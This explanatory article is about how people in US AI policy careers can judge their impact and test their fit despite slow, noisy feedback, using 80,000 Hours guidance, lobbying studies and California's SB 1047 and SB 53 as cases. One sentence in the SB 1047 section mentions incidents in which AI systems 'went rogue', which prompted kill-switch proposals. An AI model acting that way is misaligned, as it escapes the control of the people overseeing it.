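# How people in AI policy can judge their impact when feedback is slow and unclear

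## What do career guides warn people entering AI policy about?

AI policy work means deciding how governments should fund, use and regulate artificial intelligence, and putting those decisions into practice. Career guides for people entering the field in the United States offer standard advice on degrees and networking, but they also give an unusual warning that newcomers may wait years for results, that much will depend on luck, and that they will rarely be able to claim credit for an outcome.

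### From an idea to an effect

In the US Congress, aides in a member's personal office cover many subjects, while committee staff specialise and have more say over the text of bills. Civil servants in federal agencies turn laws and presidential orders into working rules. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the Commerce Department sets rules on which advanced chips American firms may sell abroad and to whom. Outside government, think tank researchers study problems and brief officials on possible solutions, and advocates lobby for particular measures or get voters to call their senators. *The US AI policy landscape* maps these jobs. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, published it in November 2025.

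A proposal must go through many steps before it changes anything. Someone has to identify a problem and work out a remedy specific enough for a particular official to act on. A legislator or agency head must then take it up. If the remedy needs a law, a committee can amend the bill, advance it or take no action. Stand-alone bills rarely pass, so sponsors often try to add their text to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Once a law passes, an agency interprets it, writes rules and enforces them. Companies or officials may then behave differently, and some time later people may be able to see whether the change reduced the harm that prompted it.

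A feedback loop is the path from doing a piece of work to learning whether it succeeded. A programmer can run a test and learn within seconds whether the code passes. A researcher who proposes a new rule on chip exports may have to wait through every step above. Feedback can also be noisy, meaning that results depend so much on chance and other people that it is hard to judge the quality of the work from them. A careful memo may have no effect because the bill containing its proposal fails, while good timing may get a careless one to the right official.

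Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a person's work. If three other groups were about to make the same proposal on chips, a researcher's counterfactual impact may be close to zero even if the proposal becomes law. Attribution means deciding how much of an outcome was due to a particular person or organisation, which gets harder as more committees, agencies and lobbyists are involved.

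Policy windows are short periods when an issue has attention and change becomes possible. They are hard to predict, and people who start learning a subject only when one opens may be too late to use it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which greatly expanded government surveillance. In 1906, new meat safety laws followed four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel set in Chicago's slaughterhouses.

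### The warnings

80,000 Hours' career review *AI policy and strategy research* reports that several experts told the organisation a lot of AI governance research may prove useless. Results take a long time to appear, and the value of the research can be hard to judge even in hindsight. When a policy does pass, it is usually hard to know whether a given report influenced it, or whether the policy was good overall. These are separate problems, because a researcher could find proof that a senator's office had copied a proposal word for word and still not know whether the resulting law helped anyone.

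80,000 Hours' career review *AI policy in the US government* lists being comfortable with "genuine uncertainty" about whether one's work is doing good among its key facts on fit, along with US citizenship and willingness to live in Washington. The review gives an example from opioid policy. Voters in the 2010s wanted federal action on opioids, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018. Deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase. Helping to pass those laws would have seemed a clear success to a staff member in 2018, but by 2022 it was much less clear how much good they had done.

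People who enter AI policy may also do harm, which is worse than having no effect. 80,000 Hours rates government work as carrying a higher risk of accidental harm than most other routes into AI governance, because governments are powerful and slow to reverse their mistakes. A think tank can correct a misguided report far more easily than Congress can undo a bad law. The review's advice to live with uncertainty therefore applies to whether people's effect is good or bad, as well as to how large it is.

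The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that helps people with technical knowledge get US policy jobs, publishes *Testing your fit for policy careers*, a guide to help readers judge whether they would enjoy policy work or be miserable in it. The guide, last updated in January 2024, separates the attributes that help in most policy jobs from those that help only in some. It also suggests tests of fit that take from a few hours to several years.

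In February 2026, 80,000 Hours put the warning in a newsletter headline, *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026). The text is milder than the headline, arguing that some roles are much more promising than others and giving no estimate of how many careers won't matter. It advises readers to build expertise and contacts before a chance to influence policy arises, stay flexible about where they work, and avoid long prerequisites such as a PhD if they expect the key decisions within a few years. On this account, part of the risk is choosing the wrong role, which people can do something about.

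80,000 Hours' older article, *Working in US AI policy* (2019), went further, telling prospective entrants that they would be taking "a big, low-probability bet". The organisation revised the article in July 2023, and it now refers readers to the 2025 guide for current advice. For the bet to succeed, a person would need to be in the relevant part of government when an important decision came up, with the right expertise and the foresight to act well. AI would have to bring major benefits or dangers. Getting countries and companies to coordinate would have to be possible, but not so easy that it happened without help. There would also have to be critical junctures, moments when a choice sets the later course of the technology and is hard to undo. All of this together seemed unlikely, so the writers expected the median person in AI policy to have little social impact.

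Some of those conditions are more plausible now than they were in 2019. Presidents of both parties have since set and revised rules on chip exports, and in September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their plans for mitigating catastrophic risks. People in AI policy now have real decisions to take part in, but it is as hard as before for a particular person to be present and prepared when those decisions come up.

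80,000 Hours still recommended the career based on its expected value, which is the average of all possible outcomes weighted by how likely each one is. If nine people in ten achieve nothing and the tenth has an impact of 100 on some scale, the average impact is 10, even though the typical person has none. A funder who backs all ten can be content with that average, but each of the ten has only one career. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the path may be a bad fit for anyone who would lose motivation from knowing that their impact would probably be very small.

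### The CSET example

80,000 Hours opens its review of policy research with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, to show that early work can become useful later. CSET researchers began working on AI policy in 2019, when most policymakers were not thinking about the technology. They studied export controls, data protection and cybersecurity. Then AI development sped up and officials looked for expertise. CSET researchers testified to Congress on how useful controls on hardware exports might be, major news coverage of AI regulation cited their reports, and the founding director became a technology and national security adviser to the president.

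This is a good example of preparing for a window, but it cannot show how often such preparation works, because 80,000 Hours chose the case for its success. Estimating the odds would also require finding the groups that picked some other obscure technology in 2019 and wrote careful reports that no official ever needed. The case is incomplete even as evidence about CSET. Testimony, citations and an appointment show that influential people paid attention, but not whether export controls would have looked any different without CSET, a kind of question that the same review describes as usually hard to answer.

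80,000 Hours describes the impact of think tanks and advocacy groups as "lumpy", meaning that it is sometimes very high but sporadic and hard to predict. It quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, who thought that most think tanks would probably fail most of the time if judged by whether they got policy implemented. *Working at a DC policy think tank*, a career guide on the EA Forum (the effective altruism movement's discussion site), says people widely accept that think tanks can have an impact, but that the average level is "far more uncertain". In a comment under the guide, a think tank employee said they were not fully satisfied with the best-known studies of the question, and attributed this partly to the loose meaning of both "think tank work" and "impact".

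### A dissent

*Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, another post on the same forum, quotes and disputes the "low probability bet" passage. Its author became much more optimistic after helping to organise a summer series of talks by about a dozen policy professionals. The author accepted that a person might have no impact for months or years, but thought that people who suit the work very well seemed likely to have several very large successes over a whole career. In the author's view, these people repeatedly put themselves in the right place at the right time rather than simply waiting to be there.

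The evidence is a handful of stories. Of three speakers who worked in the executive branch, two discussed what they had achieved. One had worked there for less than a year and did not think they had had much direct impact yet. The other had been there for several years and counted about six moments that would easily have justified a career in government, with more likely to come soon. A speaker from outside the executive branch had, over a few months, "very plausibly" secured billions of dollars in government spending for a cause the author considers very important, money that would not otherwise have gone to it. A political data scientist argued that they had had a real chance of swinging an influential election after finding a way to make one party's campaign advertisements more persuasive.

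The same speakers, who came from the executive branch, Congress, think tanks, journalism and advocacy, generally agreed that most of their work added little or nothing to what would have happened without them. The large successes came from occasional opportunities that were not obvious and that nobody else was likely to take. The people who found these opportunities had deliberately kept time free to look for them, because emergencies otherwise fill the week in many policy jobs.

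The author admits to having been unusually likely to hear from, hear about and remember people with exceptional careers, but thinks this mainly affects the evidence from the executive branch. The organisers invited the speaker with the billions and the data scientist before learning of those successes, so the author thinks their stories still make a strong case. That is a fair point about those two stories, but the sample is still skewed, because successful people are better known and more likely to be invited to speak, whether or not the organiser has heard of their best result. The author also notes that many congressional staff leave or burn out after a few years, and those who left early without achieving anything would have been unlikely guests.

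According to a footnote, some of the official's six successes had not yet produced benefits, and for some it was hard to be confident about what would have happened without the official. Even the most impressive career in the post is therefore subject to the slow and noisy feedback that 80,000 Hours warns about. The problem seems to ease in only a few jobs. At government research agencies such as IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, a programme starts only when a particular manager has had the idea, argued for it or run it. One policy professional could say with confidence that about $15 million at such an agency had moved because of them, whereas the effect of getting a certain word into a speech can't be measured in this way.

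The two sides hardly differ on slow feedback. They disagree about the lifetime odds of success, partly because they consider different people and count different things as success. The 2019 article from 80,000 Hours considered the median entrant, and its rough calculation of how many people the field could use assumed that a typical entrant had about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* is about people who are a very strong fit. The 2019 article also defined success as changing the course of advanced AI, whereas *Takeaways* counts money for other causes and an election result.

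The older article even contains stories much like those in the post. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees who spoke to 80,000 Hours could name a large positive effect of their work, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars, though 80,000 Hours could not vet these accounts. They also said they had more often done good by stopping a harmful policy than by making something remarkable happen.

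Disagreement remains about how much large successes depend on luck. A capable person should expect several in a career if they come mainly from skill at finding openings, but one success is weak evidence of another to come if it mainly depended on being near a decision when it happened to arise. A dozen talks are too few to settle this, and the optimistic view that skill matters most is of limited use to newcomers who don't yet know whether they are a strong fit. The post's criteria for a good fit include being comfortable with getting most of one's impact from occasional opportunities, which is close to the tolerance for uncertain impact that 80,000 Hours asks for.

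## Why is it hard to tell whether one person's policy work mattered?

People in policy can struggle to judge their own work for four separate reasons. Results come late, chance affects them, many people contribute to them, and a policy that passes may do no good or even cause harm. Waiting longer helps with the delay but much less with the other three problems.

### Delay

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill would impose strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. In October 2024, the people who had worked on the bill could point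 only to a failed campaign.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, then tried again with another bill, SB 53. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced amendments based on recommendations from a group of experts that Newsom had convened. Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law about transparency, that September. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened it by dropping safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. By then the first campaign looked like a partial success at best.

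A year later it looked better still. New York and Illinois had passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Ziosi et al. (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, credit SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in both states. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, which set criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems and create a register of AI auditors. Later that month he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch". The order does not yet require one, but Newsom has asked experts to consider it alongside independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom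 order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). In early December, Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reported that Newsom was planning another order to let agencies prepare for new AI safety laws before the legislature passes them.

The verdict on SB 1047 therefore depends heavily on when you judge it, and that verdict could change again. Ziosi notes that California still has to settle basic questions about SB 53, such as which companies it should cover and how officials should sort through reports of AI incidents.

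However, time has not made it clearer how much credit the 2024 campaign deserves, because each year reveals more consequences but also adds other events that could have caused them. The campaign may have helped bring about everything that followed. But Kuang links the September 2026 order to alarm over incidents in which AI systems went rogue, and that alarm might have led to a kill switch proposal even without SB 1047.

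Long campaigns are normal in American policy. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) set out to study typical lobbying instead of famous cases. They drew a random sample of organisations from federal lobbying records, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the rates at which Medicaid paid social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

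By the end of the first two-year Congress, policy had changed to some degree on 30 of the 98 issues. Two years later, it had changed on 40. On 62 issues, people were lobbying before the first Congress began and were still lobbying after it ended.

Some victories also didn't last. In 1997 the Interior Department's top lawyer issued an opinion that limited mining companies to one ore-processing site per claim, and environmentalists praised it as a way to contain the damage from large mines. The mining industry fought it in Congress and won only a small exemption. An environmental lawyer who assessed the campaign in 2000 would have counted it as a win, but after George W. Bush became president in 2001, his appointees rescinded the policy.

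### Chance

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation policy director, compared two American campaigns that made similar efforts and got opposite results. In one, supporters of health reform worked for decades, through a very public failure in the early 1990s, and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and media campaigns. They had a workable plan ready for presidential candidates and spent years in talks with groups that could have blocked it, such as small businesses. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010.

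Supporters of cap and trade, which limits total carbon emissions and lets firms trade permits to emit, campaigned for more than a decade. Their bill never reached the Senate floor, even though they got a wide range of well-funded environmental groups to support a single policy, won over many large businesses, and had the help of a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film.

Teles and Schmitt suggest that the health campaign may have won and the cap-and-trade campaign lost mainly because of "dumb luck". Two cases can't establish that, since the campaigns asked for different things and faced different opponents. Teles and Schmitt also allow that one campaign may have had more skill or enthusiasm. Still, anyone who copied the health campaign because it won would be copying much of what the cap-and-trade campaign did. Even a correct lesson can go out of date. Flooding Congress with phone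 calls was once a good way to show mass support, but it became nearly useless when everyone did it.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side with more resources won about half the time. They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue into a "side", which gave them 214 sides, and compared the resources of the sides on each issue. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so 47% of the time. Across all eight kinds of resource they compared, including members and allies in government, the better-supplied side won between 45% and 56% of the time, and none of the results was statistically significant.

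Money may still matter, because strong campaigns tend to provoke strong opposition, so the two sides were often evenly matched. Only 19 issues had a large gap in resources. Defenders of existing policy had the large advantage on seven of those and kept the policy on six. Challengers had it on the other twelve and got some change on five, or 42%, almost the same as the 41% of all issues on which policy changed within four years.

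The results were slightly more encouraging for challengers in a statistical model that held other factors constant. When their resources relative to their opponents' rose from the 20th percentile to the 80th, their estimated chance of winning some change within two years rose from 17% to 32%. After four years, resources had no significant effect. The president's position mattered more, and for a researcher with a proposal, the result of the last presidential election is a matter of luck. If the administration defended the existing policy, the estimated chance of change within two years fell from 24% to 6%.

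The averages may also hide a few very powerful groups. The Sunlight Foundation argues in *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) that spending on the two sides can cancel out overall while a few interests at the top still get their way. Baumgartner and colleagues themselves point out that existing policies may already reflect earlier lobbying, so a group can benefit from spending money just to keep them in place.

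Skill, as well as luck, could explain some of what the model failed to predict. The model covered resources, allies and obstacles, but not the quality of a side's arguments or its sense of timing. However, one person's skill is hard to detect from a handful of results.

Whether a proposal passes may reveal little about the quality of the work behind it. In an invented example, good work gives a proposal a 45% chance of passing, poor work gives it a 35% chance, and a researcher starts out thinking their work is equally likely to be good or poor. If the proposal passes, the chance that the work is good rises from 50% to 56%. If it fails, the chance falls to 46%. Even five failures, one after another, would only lower it to about 30%, and at four years each they would take 20 years.

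### Shared credit

Baumgartner and colleagues identified 2,221 major advocates on their 98 issues, or about 23 per issue. Around 40% of them were government officials, many of whom lobbied other officials. Anyone who claims credit for an outcome has to separate their own effect from that of the other advocates on the issue.

Suppose a think tank researcher writes a memo recommending a clause for a bill, and the memo raises the clause's chance of passing from 30% to 33%. In 100 such cases, the clause would pass 30 times with or without the memo, pass three times only because of the memo, and fail 67 times. So if the clause passes, the chance that the memo made the difference is 3 in 33, or about 9%.

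If the clause fails, the memo changed nothing, but it may still have been worth writing. Suppose the clause would do 100 units of good. The memo was worth three units in expectation when the researcher sent it, and the vote doesn't change that. Someone who judged it only by the outcome would value it at 100 units if the clause passed and zero if it failed.

The 9% figure assumes that the memo could only help, but a memo might also alert opponents or annoy a committee chair. Suppose that, in 100 such cases, it turned five failures into successes and two successes into failures. The clause's chance of passing would still rise from 30% to 33%, but the memo would have caused 5 of the 33 successes, or about 15%, and 2 of the 67 failures, or about 3%.

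If a policy memo raised a clause's chance of being adopted from 30% to 33%, the effect would be very hard to detect. Nobody knows the true figures for a real memo, but to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need to compare roughly 3,750 clauses that had such a memo with as many that didn't. No one writes that many memos in a career, and no two bills face the same conditions.

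People who were involved in the decision can give better evidence. If a Senate aide says that the wording came from the memo, the researcher knows that someone used it. But the aide may not know whether another group would have sent similar wording a week later.

People's shares of the credit for a policy don't have to add up to 100%. If a clause needed both a researcher's memo and a particular senator's support to pass, the researcher and the senator can each truthfully say that it would have failed without them. If two groups sent equally good memos and one would have been enough, neither group made a difference on its own, even though together they got the clause passed.

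Teles and Schmitt observe that many groups present themselves as the decisive force behind a law, although no successful campaign is the work of one organisation. For example, academics at Dartmouth College who had studied how to contain costs while improving care contributed to health reform, as did political organising that wasn't directly about health. An evaluator who looks at one organisation can therefore give it credit for other people's work or miss the benefits it created for others.

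It is also hard to tell whether campaign work changed an election. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms of November 2026, and campaign groups that favour AI safety did well while the AI industry's groups did poorly. Yet *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in the publication Transformer, found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A group's record counts every win by a candidate it backed, whatever the cause. A group that mostly backed candidates who were already likely to win would therefore have an excellent record, even if it changed no results.

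To estimate the groups' effect on the vote, someone would have to work out what would have happened in close races without their money. Even that could miss part of their influence, because legislators may act on the belief that colleagues lost votes by opposing AI safety, whether or not it is correct.

### Unknown direction

A law can also pass and do no good. Deaths rose after the opioid laws of 2016 and 2018, but they might have risen faster without those laws, which 80,000 Hours thinks had some good provisions. Tighter control of prescriptions may also have pushed some people towards more dangerous illegal drugs. To find out whether the laws helped, a researcher would have to estimate how many people would have died if Congress had done nothing.

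80,000 Hours lists several ways people working on AI policy in government could accidentally cause harm. They might tie AI safety to one political camp, making it easier for the other to dismiss. They might also hold back technology that would have been very beneficial, or give the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is.

The last of these is a possible worry about SB 53, which lets AI companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose information that the government can check, partly so that later laws can rest on better evidence. If that works, even a weak law will have been a useful start. But Teles and Schmitt warn that small reforms often convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, and can exhaust the campaigners who wanted more. If that happens, a weak law could be worse than none. California's new laws and orders in 2026 suggest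 that this hasn't happened there so far.

Writers on the EA Forum use the term "hidden failure" for projects that do no good without the people running them noticing. They describe impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness. Adoption is whether people use the work, which is fairly easy to check from users, citations or funding. Effectiveness is whether using it reduces the risk, which is much harder to see. A popular project can still address the wrong problem or offer a remedy that doesn't work. On this model, if a project's effectiveness is negative, every new user makes things worse.

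This is an argument from first principles, with no count of how many projects fail this way. Under this argument, the testimony and citations CSET collected measure only adoption.

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 podcast interview, the host asked Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at the AI company Anthropic, how confident people could be that an AI project would be positive, as opposed to neutral or harmful. The host wondered whether they could be about 60% confident, or whether the odds were more like 51/49. Karnofsky thought they were "worse than 51/49", and that the more people learned, the closer the figure would get to "50+ε%", meaning barely above half. He did not say there was a 49% chance that his actions were making things worse, although that figure has circulated on the forum. It can't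 be derived from his reply either, because the host's question grouped neutral and harmful results together.

Karnofsky said that most work that touches policy has a chance "approaching 50%" of being negative, because almost any AI policy either concentrates control over the technology or spreads it more widely. Concentration makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while wider access makes it harder to restrain dangerous systems, and it is unclear which danger is greater.

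These are one person's impressions, mainly about effects on the very long-run future. Karnofsky agreed that 60/40 odds were more reasonable for people with smaller aims, perhaps including a state official who wants companies to report accidents promptly. He also thought that doubling all the work on AI safety would have better odds than 51/49, because the errors of many different projects partly cancel out.

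## How can people test their fit and stay motivated when results take years?

People who try policy work can give up too early or too late. A capable person may leave after one bad internship, when all they learned was that one office was unpleasant. Someone else may stay for years without any sign of being good at the work, because people keep telling them that results take time.

Fit is easier to judge than impact. A fit test is something people do to learn whether they would do well in a kind of work and could sustain it. Colleagues can often judge both long before anyone knows what a law achieved.

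### Cheap tests first

The Horizon Institute's guide to testing fit sorts its suggestions by how long they take: hours to days, weeks to months, and months to years. People who start with the shortest ones can find out that they dislike the work before they move to Washington or pay for a degree.

For example, someone could spend a weekend reading SB 53, writing down what they would change, watching a committee hearing, and drafting a reply to one of the speakers. Enjoying this is a good sign of fit, while finding it difficult is much weaker evidence of a poor fit, because legal texts confuse nearly everyone at first.

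In *Doing Big Things in Policy*, an interview by Schneider for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot recommended visiting Washington for a weekend soon after starting to read about policy. He thought the most useful people to meet were often only one or two years ahead of the newcomer, since senior people forget what it was like to be new and may give advice that no longer works.

People can test their fit over weeks or months with a course, a short internship or a piece of written analysis. Longer tests include jobs and fellowships, such as Horizon's, which places people in government for up to two years or in think tanks. These can teach people a lot well before they end. Garg found that new fellows were asking him completely different questions after two months.

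Horizon also advises people to distinguish a bad supervisor or office from a bad fit. One way is to ask which problems would remain under a different boss. Long hours and sudden changes of subject would remain in most congressional offices, but a manager who humiliates junior staff is a reason to change offices. Someone who dislikes Congress itself might still be happy at a think tank, where a researcher can spend months on one question.

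People may also leave a job for reasons unrelated to fit. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, has argued that most departures in 2025 were voluntary. But Newhouse (2026), in *‘Exit survey’ of former feds finds fears of civil service politicization*, reported that many of the civil servants who left told academic researchers they had felt forced to resign, and that many were willing to return. Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh (2026), in *Trauma, Not Dignity*, argue that the administration coerced many of the resignations it used to shrink the government.

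Some of these people now have a chance to try a different part of government. Newhouse (2026), in *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs*, reported at the end of November that lawmakers and experts on Congress wanted former agency staff to apply because their experience could improve oversight of federal programmes. Someone who was unhappy in an agency could learn from a congressional job whether the problem was policy work or that agency.

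### When to reconsider

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky proposed that people in government careers test their fit by looking at how fast they are advancing by the institution's own standards and how sustainable the work feels. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, a podcast interview from that year, he said that peers and close contacts could probably tell someone how they were doing after about a year. For example, they might say that the person was being promoted at a good rate and was well regarded, or was stalling and why.

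Karnofsky thought people were more likely to succeed in work they enjoy and can sustain. People who can keep going have more time to improve, and in government, how far someone rises depends a lot on how long they stay. He also thought that doing well in a job was evidence of fit for that type of work, whatever the subject. An aide who does well on farm policy therefore has some evidence that they could do well on AI policy.

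The test works less well when an agency is cutting staff or when promotions depend on political loyalty. A strong employee may not advance then, so the opinions of experienced colleagues are better evidence of fit than a job title.

80,000 Hours sets a much shorter limit for people doing policy research on their own. It suggests that they write analyses or responses to existing work, post them on a blog, and ask for comments from people whose judgement they respect. It advises against spending much more time researching alone if, after a month or so, they have had no positive feedback and don't feel they are making much progress.

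The limits differ partly because some jobs give faster feedback than others. A researcher can finish a short analysis in a week and get comments the next. A new civil servant may need months to learn the procedures and earn enough trust to get a difficult assignment, and promotions come slowly even to people who are doing well.

They also differ because people are making different decisions. 80,000 Hours advises people who have had a bad month to change how they do research, not necessarily to give it up. Many researchers need mentors and colleagues to do their best work, especially early on, so someone who struggles alone may do well in a fellowship or graduate programme. Quitting a government job means giving up contacts and seniority that can be hard to regain, so it makes sense to look for more evidence first.

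A better setting can only help so much. 80,000 Hours notes that most research is fairly independent, and that most research careers are a poor fit for people who need to work very closely with a team.

A month is also too short to show that someone is an excellent researcher. Karnofsky guessed that a person with an excellent fit for independent research on questions about the long-run future would need about a year of full-time work to reach most of the milestones he set, which included making several new and important points and persuading several people with good judgement. The two time limits are compatible, because someone can look for some encouragement after a month and for achievements after a year. Both are rough guesses from experience, and neither Karnofsky nor 80,000 Hours offers data on how people who used these limits fared.

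### What a few years can show

People should judge their fit by frequent feedback rather than rare successes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts out equally likely to be a strong or a weak fit. In any year, a strong fit has a 20% chance of a visible win, such as an agency adopting their proposal, and a weak fit has a 10% chance.

About 51% of strong fits would go three years without a win, compared with 73% of weak fits. Someone who started with a 50% chance of being a strong fit would therefore still have a 41% chance after three years without a win, and a 24% chance after ten.

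Suppose the person looks at quarterly performance reviews instead, and that strong fits get a positive review 70% of the time and weak fits 50%. One negative review would lower the chance of a strong fit to about 38%, which is hardly a reason to quit. But if only six of the twelve reviews over three years were positive, the chance would fall to 26%, almost as low as after ten years without a win. Nine positive reviews out of twelve would raise it to 82%.

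The calculation assumes that each result is independent of the others once we know how strong the fit is, but real reviews often aren't. If the same supervisor writes all twelve reviews and disliked the person from the first week, the later ones add little to the first. People can get more independent evidence by working for several supervisors or asking colleagues in other offices for a frank opinion. Wins may be linked too, since one success can bring the contacts that lead to another.

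The example also treats fit as fixed, although people improve with practice. Someone whose six negative reviews all came in the first 18 months has a better case for staying than someone whose reviews have been getting worse. A 26% chance of being a strong fit isn't enough to decide whether to leave, because the decision also depends on what else the person could do.

Performance reviews measure how well someone does a job, not how much the job benefits the world. A congressional aide who worked on the 2018 opioid law could have earned excellent reviews that year, whatever effect the law later had. Good reviews can show that a person is able to do the job, but the person needs separate reasons to think the job is worth doing.

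### Staying motivated

People who are good at the work may still lose motivation if they never see it help anyone. In the best-known experiment on this, *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance*, Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2007) studied 39 paid callers who asked a university's alumni for donations. Some of the money funded scholarships, but the callers had no chance to meet the students who received them.

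A manager took 17 of the callers into a break room for ten minutes. They read a letter from a student about how his scholarship had changed his life, and then the student came in and answered their questions. Another 12 callers read the same letter and discussed it among themselves, and the remaining ten worked as usual.

A month later, the callers who had met the student averaged 261 minutes a week on the phone, up from 108 before the meeting. They raised an average of $503 each per week, up from $186. Neither of the other groups changed significantly, so reading about the benefits apparently wasn't enough.

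The effect was strikingly large, but the groups were small and the researchers measured only one week of work after the meeting. Assignment also depended on work schedules, because the student met the callers who arrived for work when he was available. The groups had performed similarly beforehand, which makes it less likely that the difference in schedules explains the result.

*Employees without a Cause* (Grant, 2008) describes another study of callers raising money for a public university, and argues from it that public employees would be more motivated if they could see how their work helped others. Donations again rose among the callers who learned about their impact, and did not rise significantly in the comparison group. This was a quasi-experiment, so the groups were not fully random. Both studies also concern a repetitive job with an identifiable beneficiary, whereas a policy researcher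 cannot meet the person who would have been hurt in an accident that a new rule prevented.

Policy staff can still meet people with a stake in their work, such as an official who has to enforce a rule or a family affected by the problem the rule addresses. These meetings may well keep staff motivated, but staff won't learn from them how much difference they have made. The scholarship student told the callers about the effect of the whole organisation's fundraising rather than any one caller's contribution.

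A laboratory experiment by Grant and colleagues shows even more clearly that people can be motivated by an impact they aren't having. They asked 30 undergraduates to edit job application letters for a student called Eric. Those who had chatted with Eric for about four minutes beforehand worked on the letters for 31 minutes on average, compared with 24 minutes for the others, apparently because they felt more strongly that they were helping him. But Eric was working for the researchers, and his job applications were made up.

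Garg thought it was very hard to pursue a goal for years while seeming to make no progress without at least a few peers who value the effort before it succeeds. He called such goals "water on stone" in his conversation with Schneider. A college friend in finance couldn't understand why Garg's White House work paid only about $40,000 a year if it was so important. Other people still email Garg when they finally succeed, which sometimes happens because the official who was blocking them has left government. They know he appreciates how long this work takes.

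This is one practitioner's experience, and he doesn't discuss the risk that friends who admire persistence, though helpful during a difficult campaign, can also encourage someone to stay too long in a hopeless one. It would be useful to have at least one friend who is willing to say when a campaign is hopeless.

In the same interview, Zwetsloot described a different way to waste time, which is to wait for assignments. Newcomers who do this can spend two years in Washington responding to requests without changing anything. Others are so sure of their ideas that they need to hear about patience and compromise, but he tells those who wait to decide what they want to be different in two years' time. That also gives them a date to review their progress.

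### Why people leave

Surveys of congressional staff suggest that slow feedback is only one of many strains on them. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) surveyed senior staff for the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that helps congressional offices run better. Among those with an opinion, 84% said they were frustrated that they could not help or achieve as much as they would like, and 81% felt overwhelmed by their jobs.

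Heated rhetoric from the other party had led 51% of Democratic staff and 44% of Republican staff to consider leaving, and rhetoric from their own side had led 59% of Republicans to consider it. Only 138 of about 2,700 people invited took part, so unhappy staff may be over-represented. Frustration at achieving too little could come from political deadlock or lack of time rather than from waiting to see results.

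People who think about leaving a job often stay, so it helps to know who leaves. For *Polarization and the Ties That Bind*, Brant (2024) surveyed congressional staff in 2018 and checked 12 months later whether they had left their positions. The more polarisation affected their job satisfaction, the more likely they were to want to leave and to leave. Salary predicted neither, possibly because people who care most about pay don't go to work in Congress. Staff who were unhappy with their co-workers were more likely to want to leave, which fits Horizon's advice to judge the office separately from the work.

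Motivation may also vary over a career. In The People Lab's *Public Servant Pulse*, a survey of nearly 4,800 American state and local government employees, satisfaction was higher among those with the fewest and the most years of service than among those in between. This doesn't show that unhappy mid-career staff will become more satisfied if they stay, because the survey compared different people at one time, and many who were unhappy in mid-career may have quit.

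A former software developer in Canada wrote on the EA Forum about giving up on AI policy. They had taken a master's degree in international affairs, done a government internship, and sent a senior official summaries of AI safety research every couple of weeks. They enjoyed feeling good at something again. After graduating, they applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to many organisations outside government, but got no interviews. A year after the internship ended, they were struggling to keep up with new research and no longer had the energy to continue.

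This account describes a failed job search, not years in a policy job without results. The writer left before supervisors could judge their work in a permanent post, so Karnofsky's test hardly applies. They blamed a shortage of jobs as well as their own lack of policy experience, and couldn't understand the rejections when officials and researchers kept telling them how qualified they sounded. Contacts who aren't hiring can praise an applicant without committing to anything, so applicants should give more weight to whether anyone offers them an interview or paid work.

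### If the key decisions come soon

Much of this advice assumes a long career. A year-long fit test uses about 3% of the time available if the most important decisions about AI are 30 years away, but a third of it if they are three years away, which leaves much less time to benefit from what the test reveals. When the decisions are that close, short tests and jobs that are useful in themselves become more attractive.

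In its February 2026 newsletter, 80,000 Hours warned against PhDs and other long prerequisites. It also suggested taking jobs that offer a broad network, tangible products such as policy memos, and a close view of how policy gets made, even if those jobs aren't about AI. These are forms of career capital (the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later work more effective), and people can start building them right away.

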